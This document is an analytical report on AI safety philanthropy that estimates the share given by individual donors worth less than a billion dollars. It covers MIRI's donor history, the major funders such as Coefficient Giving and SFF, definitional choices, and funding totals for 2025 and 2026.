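# How Much AI Safety Funding Comes from Individual Donors Who Are Not Billionaires

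## What is being estimated, and who pays for AI safety work?

AI safety is the research, policy work and training that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, describes a field mainly concerned with aligning AI systems with human goals and preventing catastrophes, including human extinction. The field overlaps with AI ethics, which deals more with bias, transparency and inequality, but it has its own organisations and donors. Companies and governments pay for part of the work. Philanthropy pays for much of the rest, mostly with money from a few very rich people, and nobody publishes a figure for what everyone else gives.

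Technical researchers in AI safety test how models behave in unfamiliar conditions, try to understand their internal workings, or protect them against theft. Other people draft and promote regulation, or run courses and fellowships that bring newcomers into the field. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists work that hardly anyone is doing yet, including advising on policy in neglected countries and writing better model specifications (documents that set out how a model should behave). People in the field work at research non-profits, university groups, think tanks, training programmes and advocacy groups, or alone on a personal grant.

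Most of the money goes on staff, and after that on computing power, equipment and offices. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* compares total expenses with wages in two non-profits' tax returns. The ratio is 1.6 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 for Redwood Research, which suggests as a rule of thumb that an employee costs about twice their salary. A researcher earning $150,000 would then cost $300,000 a year, or thirty gifts of $10,000. Larger organisations need far more. The research non-profit FAR.AI announced over $30 million in commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, and every principal supporter it named was an institution.

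### How the large funders arrived

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. The institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, was one of the first organisations to work on the risk of extinction from AI. During the institute's first decade, few large donors took an interest in the subject, and small donors supplied a substantial part of its budget.

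How substantial is harder to say, and the tax filings are a reason for some caution. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's examination of the institute's returns for 2002 to 2009, found that the investor Peter Thiel and several other big donors supplied most of its revenue. In 2007 three people gave a total of $323,000: Thiel $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. The author had expected "a broad donor base of small donations" and conceded the mistake. Karnofsky (2011), who was then assessing the institute for the charity evaluator GiveWell, recorded that it spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, of which Thiel gave $250,000, or 36% to 50%.

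Thiel's gifts also attracted other donations. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records a drive in the winter of 2005–06 in which Thiel matched gifts up to $100,000 and the institute reached the limit. It also records a 2010–11 drive in which Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype, and Edwin Evans offered to match up to $125,000. The early record is therefore good evidence that individuals, rather than foundations, kept the institute going. It is weaker evidence about small gifts, because all three of the 2007 donations were mid-size by the standard used here ($10,000 to $1 million a year from one person).

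AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that the whole field spent $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and about $3.3 million in 2015. In summer 2015, MIRI's executive director reported that 263 donors had given $631,957, the most the institute had ever raised in one drive (Soares, 2015). That equals about 19% of the field's estimated spending for the year, which gives an idea of how much a few hundred people could matter. The comparison is rough because AI Impacts counted spending rather than gifts and included some research inside companies.

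In 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the newly founded Future of Life Institute, nearly six times what the field had spent the year before. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, started its AI risk programme in 2016. According to Campos and Schiff, it quickly became the main grantmaker, with $330 million in grants by 2023. Its first grant to MIRI was $500,000 in August 2016. In October 2017 it gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, and wrote at the time that it aimed to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget.

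Individual donors still fund AI safety work. MIRI's most recent fundraiser, in December 2025, raised $1.8 million from about 350 people, nearly three times the 2015 sum. But Coefficient Giving alone committed more than a hundred times as much in 2025 as the entire field had spent in 2015. One charity's fundraiser does not represent all individual giving, and donors now have many more charities to choose from. Still, if individual donors' share of funding has fallen, the most likely reason is that other funding grew faster.

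### The main funders today

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder of AI safety work. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune from Facebook and Asana. Coefficient Giving supports about a dozen causes, including AI safety. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025. Good Ventures no longer supplies all of its money. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million from other donors that year, across all its causes.

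At the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), part-time recommenders assess applications, and a rich donor then pays for the grants. Tallinn has been the main funder since the fund began in 2019, and Moskovitz joined for the main round of 2026.

Behind these two stands a longer list, which Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) keeps up to date:

- Longview Philanthropy advises people who give at least $1 million a year, and runs private funds for those who give over $100,000.
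- The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. AI safety falls under its "AI resilience" programme.
- Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit formerly called Polaris Ventures, funds work on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems. It does not seek donations.
- The Astralis Foundation, a British body with a Swedish sister, pools the money of well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant.
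- Schmidt Sciences is the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt and mostly supports academics.
- The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which the former portfolio manager JueYan Zhang started in 2023, pools several donors' money for urgent grants.
- Lightcone Commons, new in 2026, lets several funders draw on one panel of evaluators. It looks for people who might distribute $50,000 or more in a round.
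- The Transformative AI Fund makes early-stage grants and takes donations from the public. EA Funds launched it in August 2026 to replace the Long-Term Future Fund.
- Manifund itself is a website where people post proposals and donors choose among them, or hand the choice to a "regrantor".

The entry thresholds on this list matter for the estimate. Someone with $300,000 a year to give is far from being a billionaire but can give through Longview or Lightcone Commons. The charity that receives the money may then record it as a grant from a fund, without naming the original donor.

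### The share as a fraction

Let x be the money that non-billionaire individuals give to AI safety in a year, directly or through a fund, and let R be all other philanthropic funding for it. The share is

s = x / (x + R)

Company and government spending stays out of both terms.

MIRI's recent income shows how the fraction works and how easily it changes. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), roughly 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and SFF matched $1.6 million of it. Early in 2026, an anonymous donor added $2.9 million and Moskovitz added $10 million, bringing the total to $16.3 million. If x is the $1.8 million, s is 11%. Counting the full published fundraiser total of $3.4 million as individual giving would wrongly give 21%, because almost half of it is SFF's match. If the anonymous donor is worth less than a billion dollars, s is 29%.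 Even for this one charity, whose accounts are unusually open, s could differ by a factor of 2.6 depending on one anonymous donor's wealth.

Estimating the split for the field as a whole is harder because the figures for x and R come from different sources. R comes mostly from grant databases and funders' announcements. A few organisations account for most of it, so a researcher can add up a fair approximation in an afternoon, but the errors are still large in dollars. Manifund warns that many of its figures are best guesses and that some money may appear twice, as when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants. Coefficient Giving's public database is also incomplete. It lists $324.3 million for 2025 in the main AI fund, but the organisation says it committed $351 million to only part of its AI work. That gap is about fifteen times what MIRI's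 350 donors gave.

No comparable database exists for x. Estimates start from surveys, pledge reports, the accounts of pooled funds, charity fundraisers and tax filings, each of which misses some donors. Some people ignore surveys or give anonymously. Even a charity can take time to count its own gifts correctly. MIRI's first count in January 2026 was just over $1.6 million, and it rose by more than 10% after staff reconciled late cheques, employers' matching gifts and grants from donor-advised funds.

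The two kinds of error do not weigh equally. For small errors, the relative error in s follows from those in x and R:

Δs / s ≈ (1 − s) × (Δx / x − ΔR / R)

When s is small, 1 − s is close to 1, so a 10% error in either x or R shifts s by about 10%. But the same number of dollars is a much larger percentage of x than of R. Suppose, for illustration, that x is $20 million and R is $400 million, so s is 4.8%. Adding an overlooked $10 million to R lowers s to 4.7%, while adding it to x raises s to 7.0%. A researcher with limited time should therefore spend most of it on x, which also has the worse records.

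The formula also shows that errors in the same direction would cancel. There is little reason to expect cancellation here, because the causes of gaps in a foundation's database are unrelated to the reasons a software engineer skips a survey.

It is also unclear who should count as a non-billionaire. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* put Tallinn's fortune at about $900 million, so a literal reading of "non-billionaire" would move most of SFF's giving from R to x.

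### Who wants the number

Charities want an estimate of individual giving so that they have some basis for a budget before year-end donations arrive. MIRI had not run a fundraiser since 2019, and before its 2025 drive it was "highly uncertain about how much support to expect". It set a goal of $6 million, which is modest if individuals give the field $100 million a year but very ambitious if they give $15 million. MIRI had raised only $515,000 from donors by Christmas Eve, and another $1.29 million came in over the last week of the year. It missed the goal and expected to spend much of 2026 on fundraising, until the two large gifts made that unnecessary.

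Someone who gives $5,000 or $50,000 may want to know what share of the total that is, but the field-wide share can mislead them because the largest funder does not fund everything. After serving as a recommender in SFF's 2024 round, Todd wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks and the organisations of the rationality community, such as MIRI. Todd guessed that many groups in those categories could reach only about a quarter of the philanthropic money. If non-billionaires supplied 5% of all funding and gave all of it to such groups, they would provide 20% of the money those groups could reach. That is an upper limit, since individuals also give to other groups. These figures describe 2024, and Moskovitz has since given MIRI $10 million.

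Observers of the field mostly care about how much it depends on a few people. Todd estimated that over half of philanthropic AI safety funding came from Good Ventures, and that organisations it supported often got 80% of their money from it. Campos and Schiff argue that grants on this scale let Open Philanthropy express its strategic preferences and ideology throughout the field. A low s would support the worry about concentration but would not settle it, because R could in principle consist of fifty independent foundations. Any figure will also soon be out of date. EA Funds designed its new fund in the expectation that a lot of philanthropic money is about to arrive, and whether s rises or falls as a result will depend on how rich the new donors are.

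## Who counts as a non-billionaire individual donor?

Here, a non-billionaire individual donor is a person worth less than $1 billion who gives their own money, directly or through a fund. Most donors are easy to classify. For example, a teacher who sends MIRI $200 counts, but Dustin Moskovitz does not. The doubtful cases, however, involve much more money than the ones that clearly count. In 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency holder gave MIRI $15.6 million, nearly nine times the total from about 350 donors in its 2025 fundraiser. A researcher has to decide how to classify such donors before calculating a total.

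### The choices behind the numerator

The $1 billion cutoff is a convention, useful mainly because Forbes and Bloomberg track the people above it, so anyone can apply it using public information. It does not isolate ordinary donors, since someone worth $900 million still counts as a non-billionaire. It is also hard to apply to people near the cutoff, because large fortunes consist mostly of company shares, and outsiders often do not know how many a person holds. For example, FutureSearch (2026), which used AI agents to estimate the wealth of 148 prominent people in AI, puts Mike Krieger, an Instagram co-founder who now works at Anthropic, at $1.5 billion, with an 80% confidence interval of $516 million to $3.3 billion.

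Researchers should also measure a donor's wealth in the year of the gift, before the gift is made. If they used today's wealth, a jump in one share price could turn a gift from 2019 into a billionaire's gift, and they would have to revise past totals. If they used wealth after the gift, a person with $1.2 billion could become a non-billionaire donor just by giving away $300 million.

Charitable pledges make the wealth test even harder to apply. FutureSearch does not subtract the Anthropic co-founders' pledges from their fortunes. But it estimates the fortune of David Silver, the AlphaGo researcher, at $2.4 billion and allows for as little as $600 million, partly because he has pledged all the proceeds of his equity to charity. Whether he is a billionaire therefore depends on whether the pledged money is still his, and it seems safer to count it as his until he donates it.

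Money often passes through several organizations before it reaches a project, so a workable test is to count the last person who could have kept it as the donor. Suppose an engineer gave $2,000 to the Long-Term Future Fund before it closed. According to Manifund, that fund contributed about $2 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, so some of the engineer's money may reach a research project as a Lightcone Commons grant. The engineer is still the donor, because the fund's managers could not have kept the money for themselves. Someone who gives through Coefficient Giving, which is looking for funders who give more than $250,000 a year, is also the donor under this test, although a researcher who looked only at the last organization to handle the money would attribute it to Moskovitz.

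A yearly figure can differ several-fold depending on whether it counts pledges or payments. In September 2026 the German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to a new AI safety fund, to be spent over three to seven years. That is between €7 million and €17 million a year, so counting the whole sum in 2026 would overstate that year's funding at least threefold. Some commitments also depend on other funders. Tallinn initially offered Lightcone Commons $10 million if other funders matched it. Counting only payments avoids these problems, but large commitments then take longer to appear in the figures.

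The remaining choice is whether to count political giving. US donors can deduct gifts to charities organised under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which may do only limited lobbying. They cannot deduct gifts to 501(c)(4) advocacy groups, which may lobby freely, or contributions to candidates and political action committees. A private foundation such as Good Ventures cannot pay for election campaigns and faces tight limits on supporting lobbying. Leaving out all non-deductible gifts would therefore exclude a kind of giving in which individuals probably have a larger share than usual.

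Donations to a group that lobbies only on AI risk fit the definition of AI safety funding, but a contribution to a candidate with opinions on AI and many other subjects fits it badly. Whatever the rule, it has to apply to both x and R, the money from all other philanthropic sources, or the share will compare two different things.

### Small, mid-size and large gifts

Non-billionaires include both students and people worth $900 million, so it helps to group donors by how much they give as well. A small donor gives under $10,000 to AI safety in a year, a mid-size donor gives $10,000 to $1 million, and a large donor gives more than $1 million. These amounts include all of one person's AI safety gifts in a calendar year, but not any employer match.

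The launch announcement for Lightcone Commons tentatively listed funders who illustrate the bands. Timothy Telleen-Lawton (about $200,000) and Andreas Stuhlmüller (about $100,000) would be mid-size donors. Two anonymous people, one giving more than $3 million and the other more than $2 million, would be large donors. Together they would give at least sixteen times as much as Telleen-Lawton and Stuhlmüller combined, but their wealth is harder to check because they are anonymous.

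A charity records only the gifts it receives, so it can put donors in the wrong band. Someone who gives $9,000 to each of three charities is a mid-size donor, but each charity will record them as a small donor. The bands are based on how much people give, not on their wealth, so a retired programmer with $30 million who gives $2 million is a large non-billionaire donor. Billionaires are excluded from x even if they give only $5,000.

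### Jaan Tallinn

The older figure of about $900 million for Tallinn's fortune is now far out of date. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei approached Tallinn in early 2021 while seeking investors for Anthropic, the AI company he had co-founded. Tallinn became one of its first investors, and Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026.

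The best current estimate of Jaan Tallinn's wealth comes from the Estonian business daily Äripäev. On the morning of Anthropic's listing, *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (2026), published in its Russian-language edition, Деловые ведомости, put his assets at €15.5 billion, or roughly $17 billion. Äripäev had estimated €10.3 billion a few months earlier.

The $17 billion estimate of Tallinn's wealth is uncertain because it depends heavily on one share price, which closed that day at $97.17, 17% above the offering price of $83. According to ERR News' *Business daily*, which reported on an older ranking, Äripäev counts stakes in companies and, in a few cases, the profits from sales, but ignores real estate and money in the bank. Rich lists can also miss people. FutureSearch's ranking of 60 AI billionaires omits Tallinn, although $17 billion would place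 him about twelfth. He would still count as a billionaire unless the estimate were about seventeen times too high.

It is less clear when Tallinn became a billionaire. An earlier Äripäev ranking, reported in Baltic News' *Paper*, put him fourth in Estonia with €644 million. Baltic News' *Two Estonians make Forbes world’s rich list again* named only Kristo Käärmann and Taavet Hinrikus, the founders of the payments company Wise, as Estonians on the Forbes list of billionaires. But Äripäev's Russian edition was calling Tallinn a billionaire by January 5, 2026, and in September Деловые ведомости's *WSJ о Яне Таллинне* (2026) described him as the richest person in Estonia. He most likely became a billionaire in 2025, but nobody can date it precisely because his stake had no market price then.

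The literal definition would count Tallinn's gifts through SFF as non-billionaire giving until about 2024 and then exclude them, so x would fall suddenly even if no one's giving had changed. It would also undermine one of the main comparisons, between individual donors and SFF, because SFF's main funder would be counted among the individual donors. The narrow and middle definitions below therefore exclude Tallinn in every year, and only the wide one follows the literal rule.

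### Cryptocurrency gifts

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave MIRI about $4 million in 2021. He also gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) cryptocurrency worth $665 million that year. These gifts and the anonymous $15.6 million donation to MIRI make 2021 an atypical year.

The anonymous donor of $15.6 million could have given 1.6% of a billion-dollar fortune or 10% of a $156 million fortune. Many more people have $156 million than have a billion, so without other evidence it is reasonable to count the donor as a non-billionaire. The same argument is stronger for the anonymous $2.9 million gift to MIRI in early 2026. Both gifts should be listed separately from the estimate of what individuals give in a typical year.

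Whether Buterin was a billionaire depends on how his tokens are valued. His gift to FLI alone was worth two thirds of a billion dollars at quoted prices, and he also held ether, so he was very probably a billionaire before he gave it. But selling a very large block of tokens pushes the price down, so the quoted price is a poor guide to what the block would fetch. If the tokens are valued at what a seller could have obtained, Buterin may have had less than a billion dollars. Because of this possibility, the wide definition includes his gifts, at their sale value, but the middle one does not.

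The gift to FLI also shows how one donation can be counted twice. FLI's listed grants for 2025 total $7.08 million, about 1% of the $665 million headline value of Buterin's 2021 donation. His money may well have funded some of those grants. A researcher who counts both the donation and the grants may therefore count the same dollars first as an individual's gift and then as a foundation's spending. The donation was also not necessarily all for AI safety, since FLI works on other risks too.

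### Pooled funds of wealthy donors

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) has raised more than $30 million and made over 150 grants since September 2023. Its donors could be engineers with a few million dollars, billionaires or other foundations. Most of its grants are also untraceable, since Manifund's database itemises only 9% of the giving it attributes to AISTOF. Some of AISTOF's grants also go out through Manifund, so a careless count could credit them to Manifund's users.

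More is known about the Astralis Foundation's dozen-plus donors. They come from several countries, and the foundation accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. By August, it had mobilised more than $60 million in 2026, which averages over $3 million per donor if it has twenty donors and over $1 million if it has sixty. Most of this money therefore probably comes from large donors or institutions. These figures don't show how many of the donors are worth less than a billion dollars. No single donor dominates, but that would also be true if fifteen billionaires gave equal amounts.

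For pools like these, let f be the fraction of the money that comes from non-billionaire individuals. The narrow definition sets f at 0, the wide one at 1, and the middle one at 0.5, which is a placeholder with no evidence behind it. Even an anonymized donor list would allow a better estimate.

### Donor-advised funds

Suppose a person worth $8 million puts $500,000 of shares into a donor-advised fund in 2026, deducts the gift from that year's taxable income, and in 2028 recommends a $50,000 grant to an AI safety charity. The sponsor that runs the account legally owns the money until the grant is made, and the grant may reach the charity under the sponsor's name. The millionaire is still the donor under the test of who could last have kept the money. The $50,000 counts in 2028, because until then it could have gone to a museum, and the other $450,000 may never go to AI safety.

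Donors should also be classified by their wealth in the year of the grant. FutureSearch notes that a donor-advised fund holds 4.6 million Anthropic shares that Dario Amodei votes only by proxy, worth nearly $450 million at the first day's closing price. If the fund received them while Amodei was still worth less than a billion dollars, classifying him by his wealth at the time of the deposit would count the whole sum, including later growth, as non-billionaire giving. Using his wealth at the time of the grant avoids this problem.

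### Employees of AI companies

Anthropic's listing valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company has 5,300 employees and that many of them will become millionaires. Most would count as non-billionaire donors under any definition, so they could be the largest addition to x in the field's history. Press accounts often group their giving with the co-founders' pledges and the company's own fund, although these are different kinds of money.

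Anthropic's seven co-founders are each worth far more than $1 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026) puts their wealth at about $20 billion each at the listing, and FutureSearch puts it at $23 billion to $24 billion each after the first day of trading. Each has pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, found that the company's filing calls the pledges voluntary and revocable and leaves the timing and recipients open. Her estimate of nearly $80 billion used the latest private share price. According to Pollard, the pledges were worth $112 billion at the offering price a month later, which is about 40% more.

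Anthropic itself plans to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, a company it will wholly own. This is corporate money, so it stays out of both x and R. It may do little for AI safety organisations anyway. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic names the effects of AI on the labour market as one possible use and says much of its public-benefit work, including safety research, will continue inside the company.

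Job titles do not reliably distinguish billionaires from other employees. Ben Mann, whom many call Anthropic's eighth co-founder, is not one of the seven who made the pledge, and FutureSearch estimates his wealth at $13 billion. It estimates that Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training, has $1.9 billion, with a range from $627 million to $4.5 billion. A gift of 1% of Mann's fortune would be $130 million, about seventy times what MIRI's 350 donors gave. A survey that recorded such a gift as coming from a member of staff would badly overstate how much ordinary employees give.

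#### Who gives the matching money

Anthropic matches its employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own. According to Olson, a programme for early hires matched donations three to one. If an early employee gave shares worth $100,000, the charity would receive $400,000. The total from non-billionaire individuals would rise by $100,000 if Anthropic counts as the donor of the match, or by $400,000 if the employee does.

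Anthropic counts as the donor of the $300,000 match under the test used throughout this section, because it could have kept the money and the employee never could. The middle definition therefore leaves the match out of both x and R, like other company money. The wide definition includes it in x because the employee's decision to give triggered it. There is some case for crediting the employee, since a generous matching scheme resembles extra pay that staff can take only as charity, and someone might have accepted the job partly because of it.

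In practice, the two parts may be impossible to separate. Anthropic works with donor-advised fund providers such as Daffy. If the employee's shares and the company's go into one account, the charity may later receive a single $400,000 grant, with no indication that three quarters of it came from Anthropic.

#### What employees have already given

Much less is known about what Anthropic's employees have given than about what they have pledged, and there appears to be no public total for their gifts to AI safety in 2026 or any earlier year. Fortune (2026) reported in January that, according to Amodei, staff had individually pledged billions of dollars' worth of shares to charities. The company says roughly half of its employees take part in donation matching, which would be about 2,650 people at the current headcount. Both statements concern charity in general.

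Staff almost certainly give some money to AI safety, given how many use the matching scheme and that some have ties to effective altruism, a movement that counts AI safety among its main causes. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, says people in AI "are giving now". But many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so most of any windfall cannot have arrived yet. When it does, AI safety will compete with other causes. The charities in Pollard's report that are preparing for it work on extreme poverty and wild animal welfare, and an employee who works on AI all day may prefer to give to something else.

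Some of the money Anthropic staff have already given is probably included in the fundraising totals of individual charities, so adding a separate guess for it would risk counting it twice. Pollard cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the valuations of leading US AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. This is a forecast of intended giving to all causes, across several companies, so it cannot serve as a figure for x in 2025 or 2026.

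### Three definitions

The narrow definition covers deductible gifts of up to $1 million per person per year that the receiving charity or public fund can trace to an individual. It comes closest to what people usually mean by small and mid-size donors. The middle definition classifies money by its original source, sets no upper limit on gifts, and adds 501(c)(4) advocacy. It best matches the question as posed. The wide definition also counts money as individual giving wherever there is serious doubt, so it is useful mainly as an upper bound.

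All three definitions count only money that donors have paid. Philanthropic money that fails a test for x is counted in R instead, except for non-deductible gifts outside a definition, which are counted in neither.

| Case | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct gift of $5,000 to a charity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gift of $2 million from a person worth $30 million | No | Yes | Yes |
| Jaan Tallinn's gifts, including those through SFF | No | No | Until about 2024 |
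| Anonymous $15.6 million to MIRI, 2021 | No | Yes, on a separate line | Yes, on a separate line |
| Vitalik Buterin's gifts to MIRI and FLI, 2021 | No | No | Yes, at sale value |
| AISTOF and Astralis | No | Half | All |
| Millionaire's grant from a donor-advised fund | Up to $1 million, if the charity knows the donor | Yes, in the year of the grant | Yes, in the year of the grant |
| Anthropic employee worth under $1 billion | Up to $1 million | Yes | Yes |
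| Anthropic employee whose estimated range straddles $1 billion | No | No, if the central estimate is above the line | Yes |
| Employer's match | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | No | No | No |
| Gift to a 501(c)(4) group working on AI risk | No | Yes | Yes |
| Contribution to a candidate or political action committee over AI policy | No | No | Yes |
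| Unpaid pledge | No | No | No |

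## How large is total AI safety funding?

Philanthropic funders committed about $565 million to AI safety in 2025, and they may commit between $1.5 billion and $1.9 billion in 2026. More than half of the money in each year comes from Coefficient Giving. These totals are unaudited and combine what funders report with outsiders' guesses about the rest.

Call the sum T. It differs slightly from x + R, the denominator of the share. Non-billionaires gave some of T through Longview, Manifund or a pooled fund, and that part belongs to x. Gifts that go straight from a donor to a charity, such as the $1.8 million from MIRI's 350 donors, appear in no funder's list. If D stands for these direct gifts, then

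x + R = T + D

For 2025, D would have to be about $57 million for the denominator to be 10% larger than T. The figure for Coefficient Giving alone could be wrong by that much.

### Where the figures come from

In October 2026, Manifund filtered the grants listed on Coefficient Giving's public fund pages by year. For 2025, it found 189 grants worth $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and 43 worth $85.0 million from the GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities Fund, for a total of $409 million. Some of the $85.0 million may have paid for work on risks other than AI, such as pandemics.

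The list also omits some AI grants. In its letter for 2025, Coefficient Giving reports more than 200 technical AI safety grants totaling $157 million. The public list shows fewer grants than that for the entire AI fund.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list is more useful for this purpose because it names the person who provided the money. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes the method used to set the amounts, called the S-Process. For each applicant, every recommender enters a curve estimating how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. The funder enters similar curves for how much to defer to each recommender. Software simulates many ways of dividing the money, the recommenders revise their curves after discussion, and the funder can adjust the final amounts.

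The published amounts are therefore recommendations, and some are never paid. In October 2026, SFF withdrew a recommendation three days after announcing it. Other entries are matching pledges, which SFF's donors pay only if the charity raises money elsewhere. For example, FAR.AI's 2025 entry is $200,000 outright plus a matching pledge of $719,000.

SFF also lists the legal entity that receives each grant, which is often different from the project. In 2024, for example, the AI Futures Project's $505,000 grant went to Epistea. A tax return might list only Epistea, so a researcher who merged SFF's list with tax filings could count the grant twice.

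Researchers can avoid some of this work by using Vipul Naik's Donations List Website or Trace, a newer compilation that Manifund launched in August 2026. Naik cautions that his site's data are preliminary and not completely vetted. Trace takes some of its records from Naik's site, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

The launch post, *Announcing Trace*, reports $2.8 billion of AI safety funding in over 4,500 grants from over 700 funders. By November 1, the Trace database had grown to $3.5 billion, more than 4,900 grants and more than 800 funders. The added records average roughly $1.75 million each, nearly three times the average at launch. A total taken from Trace can therefore be far too low a few months later, even for past years.

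Manifund lists 23 sources that Trace already uses, including funders' own databases, Form 990 filings and announcements by recipients. Jeff Kaufman is the only private donor besides Tallinn with a separate entry, so Trace is much better evidence about foundations than about individuals.

Trace also relies on an AI system for most of the tags that mark a grant's cause, and Manifund warns that these tags may be inaccurate. Wrong tags could distort the AI safety total because the data from Coefficient Giving and EA Funds includes many grants for animal welfare and other causes. A few large grants make up much of the total, so checking the tags of the fifty largest by hand would probably remove most of the error.

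The other weakness is that Manifund guesses the amounts for funders that publish nothing, and marks them as estimates. This seems right for a total, since leaving out a fund like AISTOF would count its giving as zero.

### The totals for 2025 and 2026

Manifund's funder bulletin, updated on November 1, 2026, gives these figures in millions of dollars. The last column shows the basis for the 2026 forecast.

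| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Announced plan |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 | Fundraising plan |
| SFF | 35 | 64 | Recommendations of the main round |
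| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Expected size of the first round |
| AISTOF | 15 | 40 | Private communication to Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Grants up to November 1, scaled to a year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund (Jan Beckers) | No figure | 10 | One year's part of a longer commitment |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Donations up to November 1, scaled to a year |
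| Long-Term Future Fund, now Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Money left when the old fund closed |
| **Sum** | **566** | **1,852** | |

Three small corrections to the 2025 sum nearly cancel out. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), about $29 million of SFF's $34.33 million went to AI, and most of the rest went to biosecurity, fertility, longevity and other causes. Counting only the AI portion lowers the sum by $6 million. Removing an overlap between AISTOF and Manifund lowers it by almost $2 million more. Adding FLI's $7 million in grants, which the table omits, brings the sum back to about $565 million.

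Larger errors are possible. Coefficient Giving reports $351 million for technical safety, security and field-building, $58 million less than the $409 million in the table. Using its figure lowers the total to about $505 million, which is probably too low because the figure excludes its AI policy grants.

The total also leaves out some funding. The public list for the AI fund is at least $27 million short, and there is no 2025 figure for Astralis, which deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Adding both amounts gives about $620 million, so $500 million to $620 million seems a fair range for commitments made in 2025.

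The forecast for 2026 is much less well supported, although its largest number, $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, is among the better supported. Manifund describes this as money for catastrophic risks in general, but in September Coefficient Giving reported that it was on track to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and field-building alone. Biosecurity had received more than $150 million on top of that. In August it committed $352 million to its AI portfolio, slightly more than in all of 2025. As recently as March, its chief executive had warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026.

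Four other forecasts add up to $650 million, about a third of the total, and each could be far too high:

- The OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants in June but had published no list of them by November. By late September it had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes. "AI resilience" also covers biological threats and the effects of AI on young people.
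- Longview has removed the page with the $200 million target. Its later job advertisement promised only that 2026 would be "substantially bigger" than 2025.
- Macroscopic plans to give "up to" $100 million, and this includes its work on animal welfare and on reason and democracy.
- Astralis's $100 million seems to be what it hopes to raise by the end of the year, since its target of $100 million in grants is for 2027.

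The amount AISTOF will give in 2026 is also uncertain. The forecast in Manifund's bulletin is $40 million, while the estimate in its Trace database is $25 million.

The total for 2026 would fall from $1.85 billion to about $1.47 billion if the OpenAI Foundation gave $130 million, Longview and Macroscopic repeated their 2025 figures, Astralis gave the $60 million it had raised by August, and AISTOF gave $25 million. That would still be about 2.6 times the total for 2025, so the share of a donor who gave the same amount in both years would fall by more than half.

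### Grants that last several years

Grant databases usually record the full value of a multi-year grant in the year it is approved. Coefficient Giving, for example, recently committed more than $70 million to Redwood Research over two years and $68 million to the research organisation Epoch AI over three. One year's share of these grants is about $58 million, but a list of commitments shows $138 million.

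Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that only $108 million of it is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Counting the three grants in full as 2026 funding would give $298 million, but the three organisations would have only about $166 million for their first year, even if Resolution spent its entire base grant in that time.

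A simple model shows how much this could matter when funding grows quickly. Suppose Coefficient Giving pays half of each commitment in the year of the decision and half in the following year. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Its payments in 2025 would then be

½ × $351 million + ½ × $168 million ≈ $260 million

That is $91 million less than it committed. For 2026, the same calculation gives about $676 million instead of $1 billion. The gap would be smaller with one-year grants and larger with three-year grants.

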